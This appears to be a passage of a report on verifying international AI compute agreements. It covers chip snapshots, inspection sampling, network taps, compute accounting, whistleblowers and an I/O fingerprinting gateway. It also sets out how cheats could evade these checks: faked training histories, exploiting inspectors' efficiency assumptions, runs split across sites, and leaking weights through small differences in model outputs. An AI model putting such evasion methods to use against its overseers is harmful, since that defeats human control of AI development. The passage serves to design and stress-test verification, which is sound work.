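Inspectors admitted to a declared data centre can see the chips but not what they have been used for. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has simulated the weather. Inspectors therefore need records of past work and a reason to believe them, whichever of the four views a regime is based on. Under a frontier-only agreement, for example, inspectors have to confirm the size of a declared run, and BIS has to find out whether a permitted customer kept to permitted uses.

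### Snapshots, transcripts and random inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one of the first detailed answers. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model.) The design works as follows:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The firmware also computes a hash, a short code that would come out differently if the weights changed at all, and stores it where the owner cannot alter it.
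2. The developer keeps the copied weights and a "training transcript": the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and the full weights at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the hashes.
4. For every hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to the matching weights. Inspectors rerun parts of the transcript, then check whether the run obeyed the rules.

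The design relies on training histories being hard to fake. A model's weights result from all its data and settings, so a developer hiding a forbidden run would need to find a different, innocent history that produces the same weights. Shavit thinks this is probably very difficult but leaves a secure method of checking as an open problem. Researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier check of this kind, called proof of learning. A government might also spend more on faking a history than the original run cost, a threat the earlier check never had to withstand.

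To protect trade secrets, the inspectors would at first receive only hashes of the transcript. The developer would later load the real files onto a small offline cluster that both sides trust. The inspectors would learn whether the files passed, without seeing them.

Shavit's design is itself a partial regime. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and he knew of no simple way for firmware to distinguish these jobs from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to run without the logging firmware, and he also wanted to exempt some used for teaching and small research projects. The guarantee would cover only the chips an owner lets inspectors monitor. If a fifth of a large site is exempt, its owner can keep perfect records for the rest and still have plenty of chips for a forbidden run. He hoped governments would press owners to shrink the exempt share over time.

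### How many chips inspectors must check

Random inspection works because a large training run involves many chips, and inspectors have to catch only one. If n chips carry evidence of a violation and inspectors examine each chip with probability p, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1,000 such chips and an inspection rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is 63%. It changes quickly with either number:

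| Chips with evidence | 1 in 10,000 inspected | 1 in 1,000 inspected | 1 in 100 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At low inspection rates, the chance of detection depends only on the product of n and p. It is 63% when the product is 1, 90% when it is 2.3 and 95% when it is 3. Inspectors who check 1 in 1,000 chips every month would therefore have about a 95% chance of catching the 1,000-chip violation within three months, if the evidence stays on the chips. The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise the evidence when they see it. If they miss it half the time, the 63% chance falls to 39%.

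Sampling is much more useful for detecting the largest runs than for enforcing MIRI's cap of 16 H100s. If inspectors examined 1 in 1,000 chips, they would have a 1.6% chance of finding at least one of 16 offending chips. To raise that chance to 90%, they would have to examine about 13% of all the chips in the regime.

Shavit's own calculation also allows for the chance that a chip stored no snapshot during the run. He assumes each chip saves one every ten days on average and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. If the world had 10 million H100s, inspectors would need to examine about 6,000 a year to catch a run of 1.3×10^26 FLOP, 77,000 a year for one of 10^25 FLOP, and 2.4 million a year for one the size of GPT-3.

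He estimates that 232 inspectors could do the work for runs of 10^25 FLOP, even with chips three times as fast as an H100. This assumes that one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. If the stock grew to 50 million of these faster chips, the same method would need about 1,160 inspectors, a large but not unreasonable number.

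A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove that the run exceeded the limit, because the developer might have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore offers his guarantee only for runs at least twice as large as the limit. Inspectors who want to catch every run above 10^25 FLOP would have to use a limit of half that in their calculations.

### Security features in the chip

Baker and colleagues divide the technical methods into three layers, which fail in different ways. The first extends Shavit's idea and relies on features built into the chip.

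"Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved system software. This software could record the code, model and data that each job uses, then sign a certificate with a key that the owner can't read. It could also keep a running count of certificates in protected storage. If the count is 5,000 and the owner produces 4,990 certificates, inspectors know that ten are missing.

This layer gives the most direct view of the computation, but it depends on a chip that the owner keeps for years. Hardware security has a poor record under those conditions. In 2024 alone, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies, according to an Intel report that Baker and colleagues cite. Software updates can fix some flaws, but a flaw in the circuits usually lasts as long as the chip.

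Rival governments would also have to trust each other's chip manufacturers. China would have to believe that Nvidia's firmware records only what the agreement allows, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei's. Each could ask for the chip designs and compare them with a random sample of chips it had taken apart, but Baker and colleagues list such comparisons as an unsolved research problem.

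A less ambitious version would make tampering detectable instead of impossible. Many physical attacks damage the chip, so an owner who expects random inspections risks being caught with every chip they alter. That may be enough to deter a company, which has a lot to lose, but a government that expects a decisive advantage from one hidden run might accept the risk.

### Taps on the network

The second layer uses separate devices, called network taps, to copy data as it passes between chips or servers. Both sides would examine the taps before installation. Inspectors would then compare the copied traffic with the declared job. A training run produces regular exchanges of corrections to the weights, which should not appear in the traffic of a site declared to be running weather simulations.

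The links between individual chips are the best place for a tap, but also the hardest place to add one. They carry around a terabyte per second, and their makers often keep the designs secret, so adding taps would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Links between servers are slower, at about 100 gigabytes per second, and easier to modify, but a tap there would miss everything that happens inside a server. Even there, the data would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the taps would have to keep only a random sample.

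Once inspectors have the sample, they need to determine whether only the declared program could have produced it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could either predict the traffic from the declared program or reconstruct the program from the traffic. Neither approach is a complete method yet. Inspectors also could not read encrypted traffic from the taps unless the operator shared the keys under controlled conditions. Traffic that leaves the site raises separate problems, which are covered in the next section.

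### Power meters and repeated work

In the third layer, sensors measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals from outside the chips. The power experiments described earlier suggest that these readings alone give only a rough idea of what a chip is doing. Baker and colleagues therefore combine them with two tests, and a site can pass either one while failing the other. Re-execution tests whether a declared job is genuine, and compute accounting tests whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips could have done.

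To re-execute part of a training run, inspectors choose two neighbouring sets of saved weights from the developer's transcript. They train from the earlier set on the data declared for that interval and check whether the result matches the later set. Small random differences in the hardware accumulate during training, so the match is approximate and the inspectors must decide how large a difference to tolerate.

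Inspectors can realistically repeat only a small part of a large training run. One per cent of a 10^26 FLOP run is 10^24 FLOP, which would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s about a month at 40% of peak speed. If much of the transcript is false, a small sample will probably reveal it. But a transcript that joins two different runs might contain just one false interval. If it has 1,000 intervals and inspectors repeat 1% of them, they have a 1% chance of picking the false one.

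Inspectors therefore also need tests that take little enough computing to run on every interval. They can look for sudden jumps in the weights, for example, or check that the model fits the data it was just trained on better than other data. They can require the developer to use verifiably random starting weights and data order, which makes it harder to fake a training history. Baker and colleagues describe these defences as powerful but note that the experimental evidence is limited. Nobody has proved that they rule out attacks that researchers have not yet thought of.

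Reinforcement learning weakens one of the better defences, which is to have the developer commit to the order of the training data in advance. The developer cannot do this if the model generates the data during training. The resulting gap in the record grows as post-training takes up a larger share of the compute.

### Making the hours add up

In a simple example of compute accounting, a site runs 100,000 H100s for 30 days, which gives it 72 million chip-hours. Inspectors confirm the declared jobs by re-execution and calculate that those jobs needed 64.8 million chip-hours, or 90% of capacity. The remaining 7.2 million chip-hours equal 10,000 chips running all month.

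At 40% of peak speed, the missing hours could have paid for a substantial training run:

| Share unexplained | Equivalent in H100s | Possible computation in 30 days | Comparable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 10^25 FLOP | The EU's threshold for systemic risk |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's ban on training |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10^23 FLOP | MIRI's ban on post-training |

The missing 10% may also have an innocent explanation. Chips break, wait for repairs or stand idle between jobs. Slow periods after restarts cut the Beam developers' average from 21% of peak speed to 18%. An inspector who assumed 21% throughout could not have explained 14% of their chip-hours.

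The inspectors also have to estimate how fast the declared jobs could have run. Suppose they assume 40% of peak speed, but the operator reaches 44%. The operator can then finish the declared work in 91% of the time and use the remaining 9% for something else, while the declared work still appears to fill all the hours. The inspectors could guard against this by assuming 50%, but then an honest operator who averages 40% could account for only 80% of the hours. Any assumption strict enough to expose a skilled cheat will also lead inspectors to suspect some honest companies that are slightly inefficient.

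Baker and colleagues suggest reducing the error by modelling what similar clusters can achieve and giving inefficient operators technical help. An operator who reaches the assumed speed saves money and is easier to check, though governments may not want to improve a rival's data centres.

Inspectors can make a second estimate of the total work from power readings, by multiplying the electricity the chips used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. But the energy per operation depends on the type of job, the precision of the numbers, the temperature and the age of the chip. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed changed by 1% to 2% with the time of day. At the site in the table, 1% of the total work is enough for an entire run that MIRI would forbid.

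A third option is to compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern each declared job should produce. This could expose an operator who had found a faster method, because the method would probably change the pattern. Inspectors would need a reference machine to learn the right pattern, and nobody has established how easily an operator could imitate it.

Accounting from outside the chip therefore seems promising if the concern is undeclared use of 10% of a large site, and much less so if it is 1%. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend these methods where a modest undeclared share would not be a major concern, and expect such cases to become rarer as dangerous models need less compute.

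### What employees know

Inspectors can also ask people what a data centre has done. Baker and colleagues counted 85 core contributors to GPT-4 at OpenAI and 712 to Google's Gemini. Technicians, suppliers and accountants might also know something.

A whistleblower programme would have to protect staff whom their own government may be watching. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company regularly send all relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control, for visits of equal length, so that nobody attracts attention by going. There, employees could read what the company had declared about their own work and say whether it was true. Rewards might help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives successful whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines.

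Interviews could also catch people who do not intend to confess, since a group that has to make up an account of a month's work may contradict itself. Both sides would agree on the questions beforehand to keep trade secrets out of the interviews.

By the sampling formula, a violation is more likely to be reported when more people know of it. If 100 people knew and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63%. With 20 people it would be 18%. But real employees' decisions are not independent. A government can choose loyal staff, divide the work so that few understand it, and punish families. Baker and colleagues admit that they can't say how effective these methods would be, and they expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs.

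Whistleblowers and interviews are still useful because they need little new technology and cover weaknesses in the other layers. Altering thousands of chips undetected would take skills that few people have. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, including graduate students. Governments could also use their intelligence services, mainly to look for undeclared sites.

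### Chips already in use

Most of these proposals would be easier to carry out if every chip were built with the right features. In 2023, Shavit noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the features his design needs, and that governments might be unable to adapt or even find some of them. The stock has since grown to millions. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

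Some existing chips need only new firmware. The H100 already has a secure boot process and a secret key fixed in the hardware at manufacture, so it can prove to some extent which software it is running. Where a chip can't do this, Shavit suggests attaching it permanently to an ordinary processor that can. Any weaknesses in the existing hardware remain with either method.

External devices avoid that problem, and operators can add them to almost any machine. Power meters could go on the supply to each server, and taps on the cables between servers. Cameras and tamper-evident seals would protect both. One sensor per chip would give the most precise readings, but a company with 3 million chips would need 3 million sensors. One sensor per rack of about 100 chips would reduce that to 30,000, but the errors would be larger.

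Chips that nobody adapts for monitoring set a lower limit on the size of training run the regime can detect. If 10,000 H100s in declared sites have no reliable monitoring, their owners could use them for a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month, however well inspectors monitor the other chips. The limit matters less as the unmonitored chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, provided that algorithms don't improve faster than the chips age.

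### How ready the methods are

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, based on published research. The scale runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". These ratings bear most directly on what a declared site has done:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Currently deployable |
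| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Recognising training from chip and network readings | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term if not |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Hardware certificates for each job | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Requires R&D |
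| Separate secure processor beside the chip | Requires R&D |

The methods that work now can show that chips are present, busy and probably training something. Inspectors would need the methods in the lower half of the table to learn which model the chips trained, on what data and with how much compute. Ansari calls this a structural mismatch, because a treaty between rivals depends most on the least mature technology.

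One design for counting operations on the chip uses 10,000 small security circuits, which would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. But Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototype of on-chip mechanisms, and an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the features. Sufficiently widespread use would take another four years, so a government that ordered the work today would wait between five and a half and eight years.

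Experiments have already made parts of the assessment out of date. Ansari says that no published study gives false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, and that nobody has systematically tested workload recognition against deliberate disguise. The experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, described earlier, provide evidence on both points, though only from a few chips at a time. Amodo Design's pilot and the attacks on Lucid Computing's equipment should provide evidence from whole racks. The ratings in the lower half of the table still stand, because recognising that a chip is training is much easier than reconstructing what it trained.

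Funding has been small for a problem of this size. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in 2024 grants, about the price of 137 H100s, for secure processors that sit beside AI chips.

### When an honest site fails a check

Inspectors can't tell from a failed check alone why it failed. The operator may have cheated, or may have updated software, lost a log file or run the site less efficiently than the inspectors assumed. Random hardware faults are probably a minor problem. Studies that Baker and colleagues cite found up to 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. If that rate applies to AI chips, a site with 100,000 of them would have about two errors a month, and repeating the calculation would resolve most of them. Mistaken estimates of efficiency would affect many more sites, and repeating the estimate would give the same wrong answer.

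If cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate check would flag mostly honest sites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 sites are cheating, and that a check catches 90% of cheating sites and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It would flag 90 cheating sites and 495 honest ones. Applying a second, independent check with the same error rates to the flagged sites would leave 81 cheating sites and about 25 honest ones, a much better basis for an accusation. But the checks have to be able to fail for different reasons. If both rely on the same assumption about chip speed, an error in that assumption could make both flag the same honest site.

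This is the best argument for using several layers, and also for starting with the mildest response. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps:

1. Ask the operator for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. Inspect the suspicious chips, jobs or employees more closely than the rules normally require.
3. With the operator's cooperation, let more people see the confidential records.
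4. Demand that some or all of the chips stop while the investigation continues.
5. Impose a partial penalty if the evidence remains suggestive but incomplete.

The second step discourages carelessness as well as cheating, because a close inspection takes up the operator's time. The fourth step could be very expensive for an innocent company, but skipping it may let a forbidden training run finish. Governments would need to agree beforehand on how much evidence justifies that step. Cheats will have a ready explanation if governments excuse every anomaly as a technical fault, but the agreement may collapse within a year if they never accept that explanation.

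Inspectors may also prove that a violation happened without knowing who was responsible. A cloud provider can say that its customer misled it, and a government can say the same of a company. Baker and colleagues would require providers and host governments to report violations, since they should notice them before an international inspector does. A prompt report would then suggest that the customer was responsible, while a failure to report would suggest that the provider or government was involved. But failure to report is weak evidence until experience with the reporting system has shown that an honest provider would normally notice a violation.

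### A test that could settle the question

Companies and governments could settle much of this argument with an experiment in a working data centre. It would need several thousand chips, real customers and the usual breakdowns, software updates and idle time, because the errors hardest to deal with come from ordinary operation. An independent team would try to hide training runs of an agreed size. The team would have full knowledge of the monitoring equipment and control of the site's own computers, and the inspectors would not know when it was active. A second team would try to steal the operator's models through the inspection equipment, since no company will accept monitoring that leaks them.

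The test would have to run many times. Catching 29 hidden runs out of 29 would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that inspectors catch at least 90% of such runs. They would need about as many honest periods without a false accusation to claim that they wrongly accuse fewer than 10% of honest sites. Running both sets of tests one month at a time would take almost five years, so several sites would have to take part at once.

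The size of the hidden run should depend on the agreement being tested. The attackers might use 10% of the chips to test a frontier-only agreement, but they should use 1% or less to test MIRI's draft at a site of 100,000 H100s. Inspectors would probably fail the second test with present methods. The attackers' skill matters just as much. Baker and colleagues suggest an international competition or teams from intelligence agencies, because a state may be able to defeat equipment that a hired security firm cannot.

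If the attackers kept succeeding with 10% of the chips, even supporters of frontier-only monitoring would have little reason to trust the technical layers against a hostile government. They would have to rely on employees to speak up, or limit how many chips each site may hold.

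## Can work pass between monitored and unmonitored computers?

Even perfect records of a declared site describe only what happened inside it. Chips, weights, text and people can all leave, and some of these could help an unmonitored developer more than the developer's own chips do. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about 188 years to perform the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B, while the finished weights, at 810 gigabytes, can be copied in an afternoon over a good connection.

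### Chips that leave a declared site

An owner can turn monitored compute into hidden compute by taking chips out of a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather stop the chips from leaving, because they expect that inspectors would struggle to find lost or stolen chips, which look like other computers from a distance.

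The proposed measures are mostly old-fashioned. Owners register every chip, inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers, and cameras watch the racks. Everything that enters or leaves the building passes through a gate that both sides monitor, as happened at some missile factories under the START nuclear treaty. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips within a year and monitoring gates within two, if governments wanted it. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres already have security cameras, so the main change would be who can see the footage.

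*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also proposes that data-centre chips be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and places that destroy them, or in transit between these for a limited time. An inspector who finds a large stock of chips anywhere else has found a violation, and doesn't need to establish what the chips computed.

Inspectors can detect missing chips with fairly small samples. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors matching chip identifiers to the declared inventory. If 1% of the chips were missing, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% were missing, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

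Broken chips complicate the count. Meta's figures for training Llama 3 suggest about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or 48 a day at a site with 100,000 chips. If one failure in ten ruined a chip, the site would scrap about 1,750 chips a year. Inspectors would have to see those chips destroyed, because otherwise the site's operator could claim that missing chips had broken.

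### Runs divided among several sites

A developer can also leave the chips where they are and divide the work. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each replace one with 100,000. When each reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, together they would have performed 2×10^26 operations, twice New York's threshold. Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford to divide the run, even if that made it 30% more expensive.

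Developers have already trained large models across more than one site, as Google did with Gemini, and a ban would give cheats more reason to do so. Scher and Thiergart therefore warn that a regime might have to monitor fairly small data centres, which undermines the usual plan of exempting sites too small for a large training run.

The methods for recognising training described earlier don't solve this problem. A cloud provider using them might learn that a customer was training a model, but not that customers of three other providers were training the same one. Somebody would have to combine the providers' records and look for common owners, shared payments or data passing between the sites.

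Inspectors might not be able to detect the run from the volume of data alone, and would need to know what the data were. If the sites exchanged a full set of corrections for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B once an hour, each would send an average of 225 megabytes per second. A site with 5,000 chips that was serving text might already send up to 2 gigabytes per second, so the exchange would add about 11%, roughly what a busy evening might add.

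Verifiers could also ask the people involved. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip to remain useful even if a developer splits its work over fairly small clusters.

### Weights that leave, lawfully or otherwise

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, monitoring the developer's chips no longer helps, and the regime can only try to limit what others do with the model. Researchers are looking for ways to make published models harder to retrain for harmful purposes. According to Scher and Thiergart, most of that work assumes an attacker with less than 1% of the original training compute, while a government might use more than 100% of it.

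Even 1% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8×10^23 FLOP, almost four times the post-training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. 1,000 hidden H100s could perform that much computation in 11 days. If a published model were dangerous without further training, Scher and Thiergart think governments might have to monitor inference too, possibly even on personal laptops if the model were small enough. It would be far easier to decide before publication whether a model is safe to release.

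Unpublished weights are easier to control because a developer can keep them in a few buildings. Scher and Thiergart suggest that this may be the only chance to monitor all use of a model. Protecting weights against the most capable governments could take many years, so they want the work to begin early.

An international agreement also needs security that companies don't normally provide. A company protects its weights from thieves, but a rival government would worry that the company might send its own weights to a secret site. The rival therefore needs evidence that even the company can't move the weights out unnoticed.

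### Recording everything that crosses the cable

Cankaya and four co-authors propose a way to supply that evidence in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Every cable between a cluster and the outside world would pass through a gateway that keeps a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the traffic. The steps are:

1. The operator isolates the cluster so that data can enter or leave only through the gateway.
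2. A device in the gateway computes one fingerprint for each agreed group of data packets. The auditor receives the fingerprints and nothing else.
3. A second device, called an active warden, removes hidden signals. It overwrites technical fields in which a sender could hide a message and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
4. The operator stores the original data.
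5. The auditor later picks fingerprints at random. The operator must load the matching data into a secure facility, which recomputes the fingerprint and can rerun the job.

Suppose each fingerprint covers 150 packets, and a model gives two answers of 120 and 70 packets. The first fingerprint covers all of the first answer and the first 30 packets of the second. If the auditor challenges that fingerprint, the operator has to supply both prompts and both answers, and the facility must reproduce the same 150 packets. An operator who had sent something else would need to find legitimate data with the same fingerprint, which is practically impossible.

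The auditor only needs to check a small random sample of the traffic records. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of revealing it, regardless of the data centre's size.

### Why the two sides need not trust the same chip

An auditor will not trust the operator's device to report honestly, and the operator will fear that the auditor's device leaks trade secrets. A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but it would be very hard to make. A 2026 working paper by Cankaya for MIRI cites researchers who sabotaged a chip during manufacture without adding any components, a change that is almost undetectable even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build jointly trusted electronics and have succeeded only for extremely simple tasks.

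Cankaya and co-authors rely on optical splitters instead. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. It contains no electronics, and either side can inspect it under a microscope. The gateway uses splitters in three ways:

- The auditor's device computes the fingerprints. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything it sends, and the operator compares this with its own calculation.
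- The operator's equipment resends the fingerprints at controlled times, so that the auditor's device can't signal through their timing. Another splitter lets the auditor check that the operator hasn't changed them.
- The warden needs random numbers that neither side has chosen. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and a simple calculation combines the two. Both sides can then watch through splitters to see that the warden uses the result.

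Each side therefore has to trust its own processors and the glass, but not the other side's processors.

Fingerprints can still reveal secrets if they cover too little text. A model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so an auditor who received one fingerprint per token could compute the fingerprint of every possible token and find the match. With a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining, the auditor could guess meaningful passages of up to about seven tokens within a month. Cankaya and co-authors recommend sending at least ten tokens together, or computing each fingerprint over many packets.

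The secure facility needs similar protection because it handles the original data. In the MIRI design, it sits inside the operator's data centre and contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. It releases a result only if all of them agree.

### What the gateway would cost, and what nobody has tested

Cankaya and co-authors expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, with parts costing less than labour. They estimate that a full-scale site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, would send out about 40 gigabytes per second if every token travelled in its own 200-byte wrapper. Storing a year of this output would take 1,260 million gigabytes of disk and cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site.

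That figure is pessimistic about the wrappers, which an operator could compress or leave out. But it covers only bare disks and assumes most traffic consists of answers to customers. The MIRI working paper lists the real mix of traffic at AI data centres as an open question, and says its estimate for taps at the site boundary would fail if total traffic were more than a hundred times the expected customer traffic. The paper's target for a full verification system is under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1%.

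The gateway is still a design. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Its parts are more mature. Stock exchanges already record and time-stamp traffic with similar equipment, and researchers have built a fast warden from a reprogrammed network switch. The MIRI paper favours a warden with its logic fixed in the circuit, which nobody has made yet.

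The largest known leak is through the model's own answers. If reruns match only approximately, a dishonest operator can hide data in the small differences allowed, at a rate Cankaya and co-authors put at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the operator controls every answer. Exact reruns would prevent most of this leakage, so Cankaya's work on matching outputs to the last bit matters as much here as in an inference-only regime.

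The gateway also does not restrict hidden messages going into the cluster, because customers' prompts and files can contain almost anything. It stops the results of a forbidden job from leaving the cluster but does not stop the job itself, so inspectors would still need compute accounting. And data could escape by radio or through the power lines. According to the MIRI paper, holding such leaks below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

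A reader of the paper's forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, objected that the system fails if a government can build data centres that the auditor doesn't know about. The reply accepted this and left the problem to be solved politically.

### Training across several monitored sites

Cankaya and co-authors designed the gateway for inference clusters, which answer customers' requests. Such a gateway can surround as few as several hundred chips, because the traffic crossing it is mostly prompts and answers. Training is harder to monitor. According to the MIRI paper, inspectors would need either a boundary around the whole training cluster or taps on its internal links, with the drawbacks described earlier.

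Auditing is also harder when a run spans several sites. The work at one site depends on corrections from the others, so an auditor who wants to rerun part of it needs data from all of them. The sites may belong to different companies or be in countries with different inspectors.

One suggestion is to match the sites' records. A transfer from one monitored site to another passes through two gateways, so its fingerprint should appear in both records. If there were many matches, the auditor would treat the two sites as linked and could compare their combined training compute with the threshold. A large transfer with no match must have gone somewhere without a gateway, so the auditor would have good reason to ask about it.

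The parts of a divided run have to communicate, so comparing fingerprints this way would produce evidence of the run. The fingerprints would match only if both gateways grouped the packets in the same way and the data was not encrypted differently for each part of the journey. Companies might object that the matches reveal who works with whom. The idea deserves a trial because, without something like it, each site in a divided run could pass its own inspection.

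### Keeping AI data centres apart

A gateway is useful only if the cluster has a clear boundary, but many data centres mix AI chips with ordinary computing. Scher and Thiergart recommend putting AI chips in separate buildings. Inspectors could then restrict a building's network traffic or shut it down without interrupting service to a bank or hospital that uses the same site.

Separation also makes measurements easier to interpret. Suppose a building draws 100 megawatts, half of it for ordinary computing whose power use varies by 5%, or 2.5 megawatts, during the day. A thousand H100s with their cooling need roughly 1.5 megawatts, so inspectors could easily miss them if they metered only the whole building. In a building that held only declared AI chips, inspectors could compare the reading with the declared jobs.

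Scher and Thiergart also advise against putting AI data centres on sensitive military sites. An inspector counting chips there might see something secret, so the host government would have good reason to refuse entry, whether or not it was hiding anything. They think governments could put both kinds of separation in place within one to two years. That seems quick for existing buildings, where cloud companies would have to move equipment, but new sites could follow the rule from the start.

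Governments will probably want some AI chips for military use. Inspectors may be able to negotiate access to those chips if they are in a separate building outside the military base. But if an agreement exempts the chips from monitoring altogether, housing them separately does not stop work from moving to them.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek described training several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers.

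This takes very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 32-billion-weight model would take about 8×10^20 FLOP, or 33 hours on 16 H100s. Most of the compute went into training R1.

DeepSeek owned both models in that case, but some companies say rivals have used their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are accusations by competitors, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the exchanges improved the resulting models.

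Fingerprinting would not have prevented any of this, because each answer would match a declared request to a declared model, and nothing would be hidden in the traffic. Bandwidth limits would not help much either. At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges come to about 64 gigabytes of text, which a single rack could send in about a week under Clymer's cap of 100 kilobytes per second.

The company selling access is in a better position to act, because it can verify customers' identities, limit how much each one buys, and look for accounts that behave alike. Scher and Thiergart propose automatic filters for forbidden requests, such as help with cyberattacks, and note that a filter can miss most of them and still be useful if the violator has to send many. A filter that caught only one in 10,000 forbidden requests would almost certainly catch at least one among 100,000. But the questions used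 for distillation may look ordinary, so the pattern across accounts is probably more revealing than any single request.

Such checks work only if the seller wants them to. A developer would have no reason to enforce them if it were secretly helping an unmonitored site, such as a small hidden cluster that relies on the developer's monitored chips for inference.

### Ideas and people

Better training methods make every chip more useful, including the unmonitored ones. If new methods keep making training three times more efficient each year, a secret laboratory that learned of two years' improvements would gain as much as if it had nine times as many chips.

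Limiting bandwidth cannot stop all work from passing between monitored and unmonitored computers. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leave a data centre, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new method would take 80 seconds, and a researcher could remember the method without transmitting anything.

Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping track of experts. They estimate that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacture, and think governments could begin checking within a year that these people were not working on secret projects. This might reveal a project that chip monitoring had missed. It would also mean watching people who had done nothing wrong, which is also an objection to MIRI's draft treaty. A narrower rule might cover only staff who had worked on restricted methods, but it would not cover new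 researchers who learned those methods from published papers.

### Which flows to test

Rules for chips and data centres can limit the removal of chips, and gateways may eventually limit the bulk removal of unpublished weights and the exchange of work between monitored sites. Publishing weights, selling a model's answers and sharing research each need their own rules, because each can help an unmonitored developer even when every monitored chip does what its owner declared.

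Two pilot sites with gateways could test the less certain claims. An independent team with full control of the sites' software would try to get a one-terabyte file out within 30 days, which requires about three megabits per second. Cankaya and co-authors calculated a leak 13 times faster than that for a very large cluster, while a limit of one kilobit per second would be 3,000 times slower. In other months, the team would train one model across both sites, and the auditors would have to use only fingerprints and random challenges to identify when the sites had worked together.

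To test distillation, a second team could buy a strong model's answers through ordinary accounts until the seller noticed, then use them to train a model on 16 H100s. Comparing it with a model trained on the same chips without the answers would show how much they helped. If the gain were large, any cap on unmonitored chips would have to be set on the assumption that their owners can train on a strong model's answers.

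## How much computing power could stay hidden?

Nobody knows how many chips an owner could hide from inspectors. The number matters because work done on monitored chips can make a small unmonitored cluster much more useful. To estimate the number, researchers can count the chips that factories have made and subtract those they can trace, or they can look for buildings that might hold the rest.

### Counting the chips

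Koopmanschap and Barten begin with Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million AI chips. This figure is probably in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's total in that unit is about the same. Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of them to specific companies and another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

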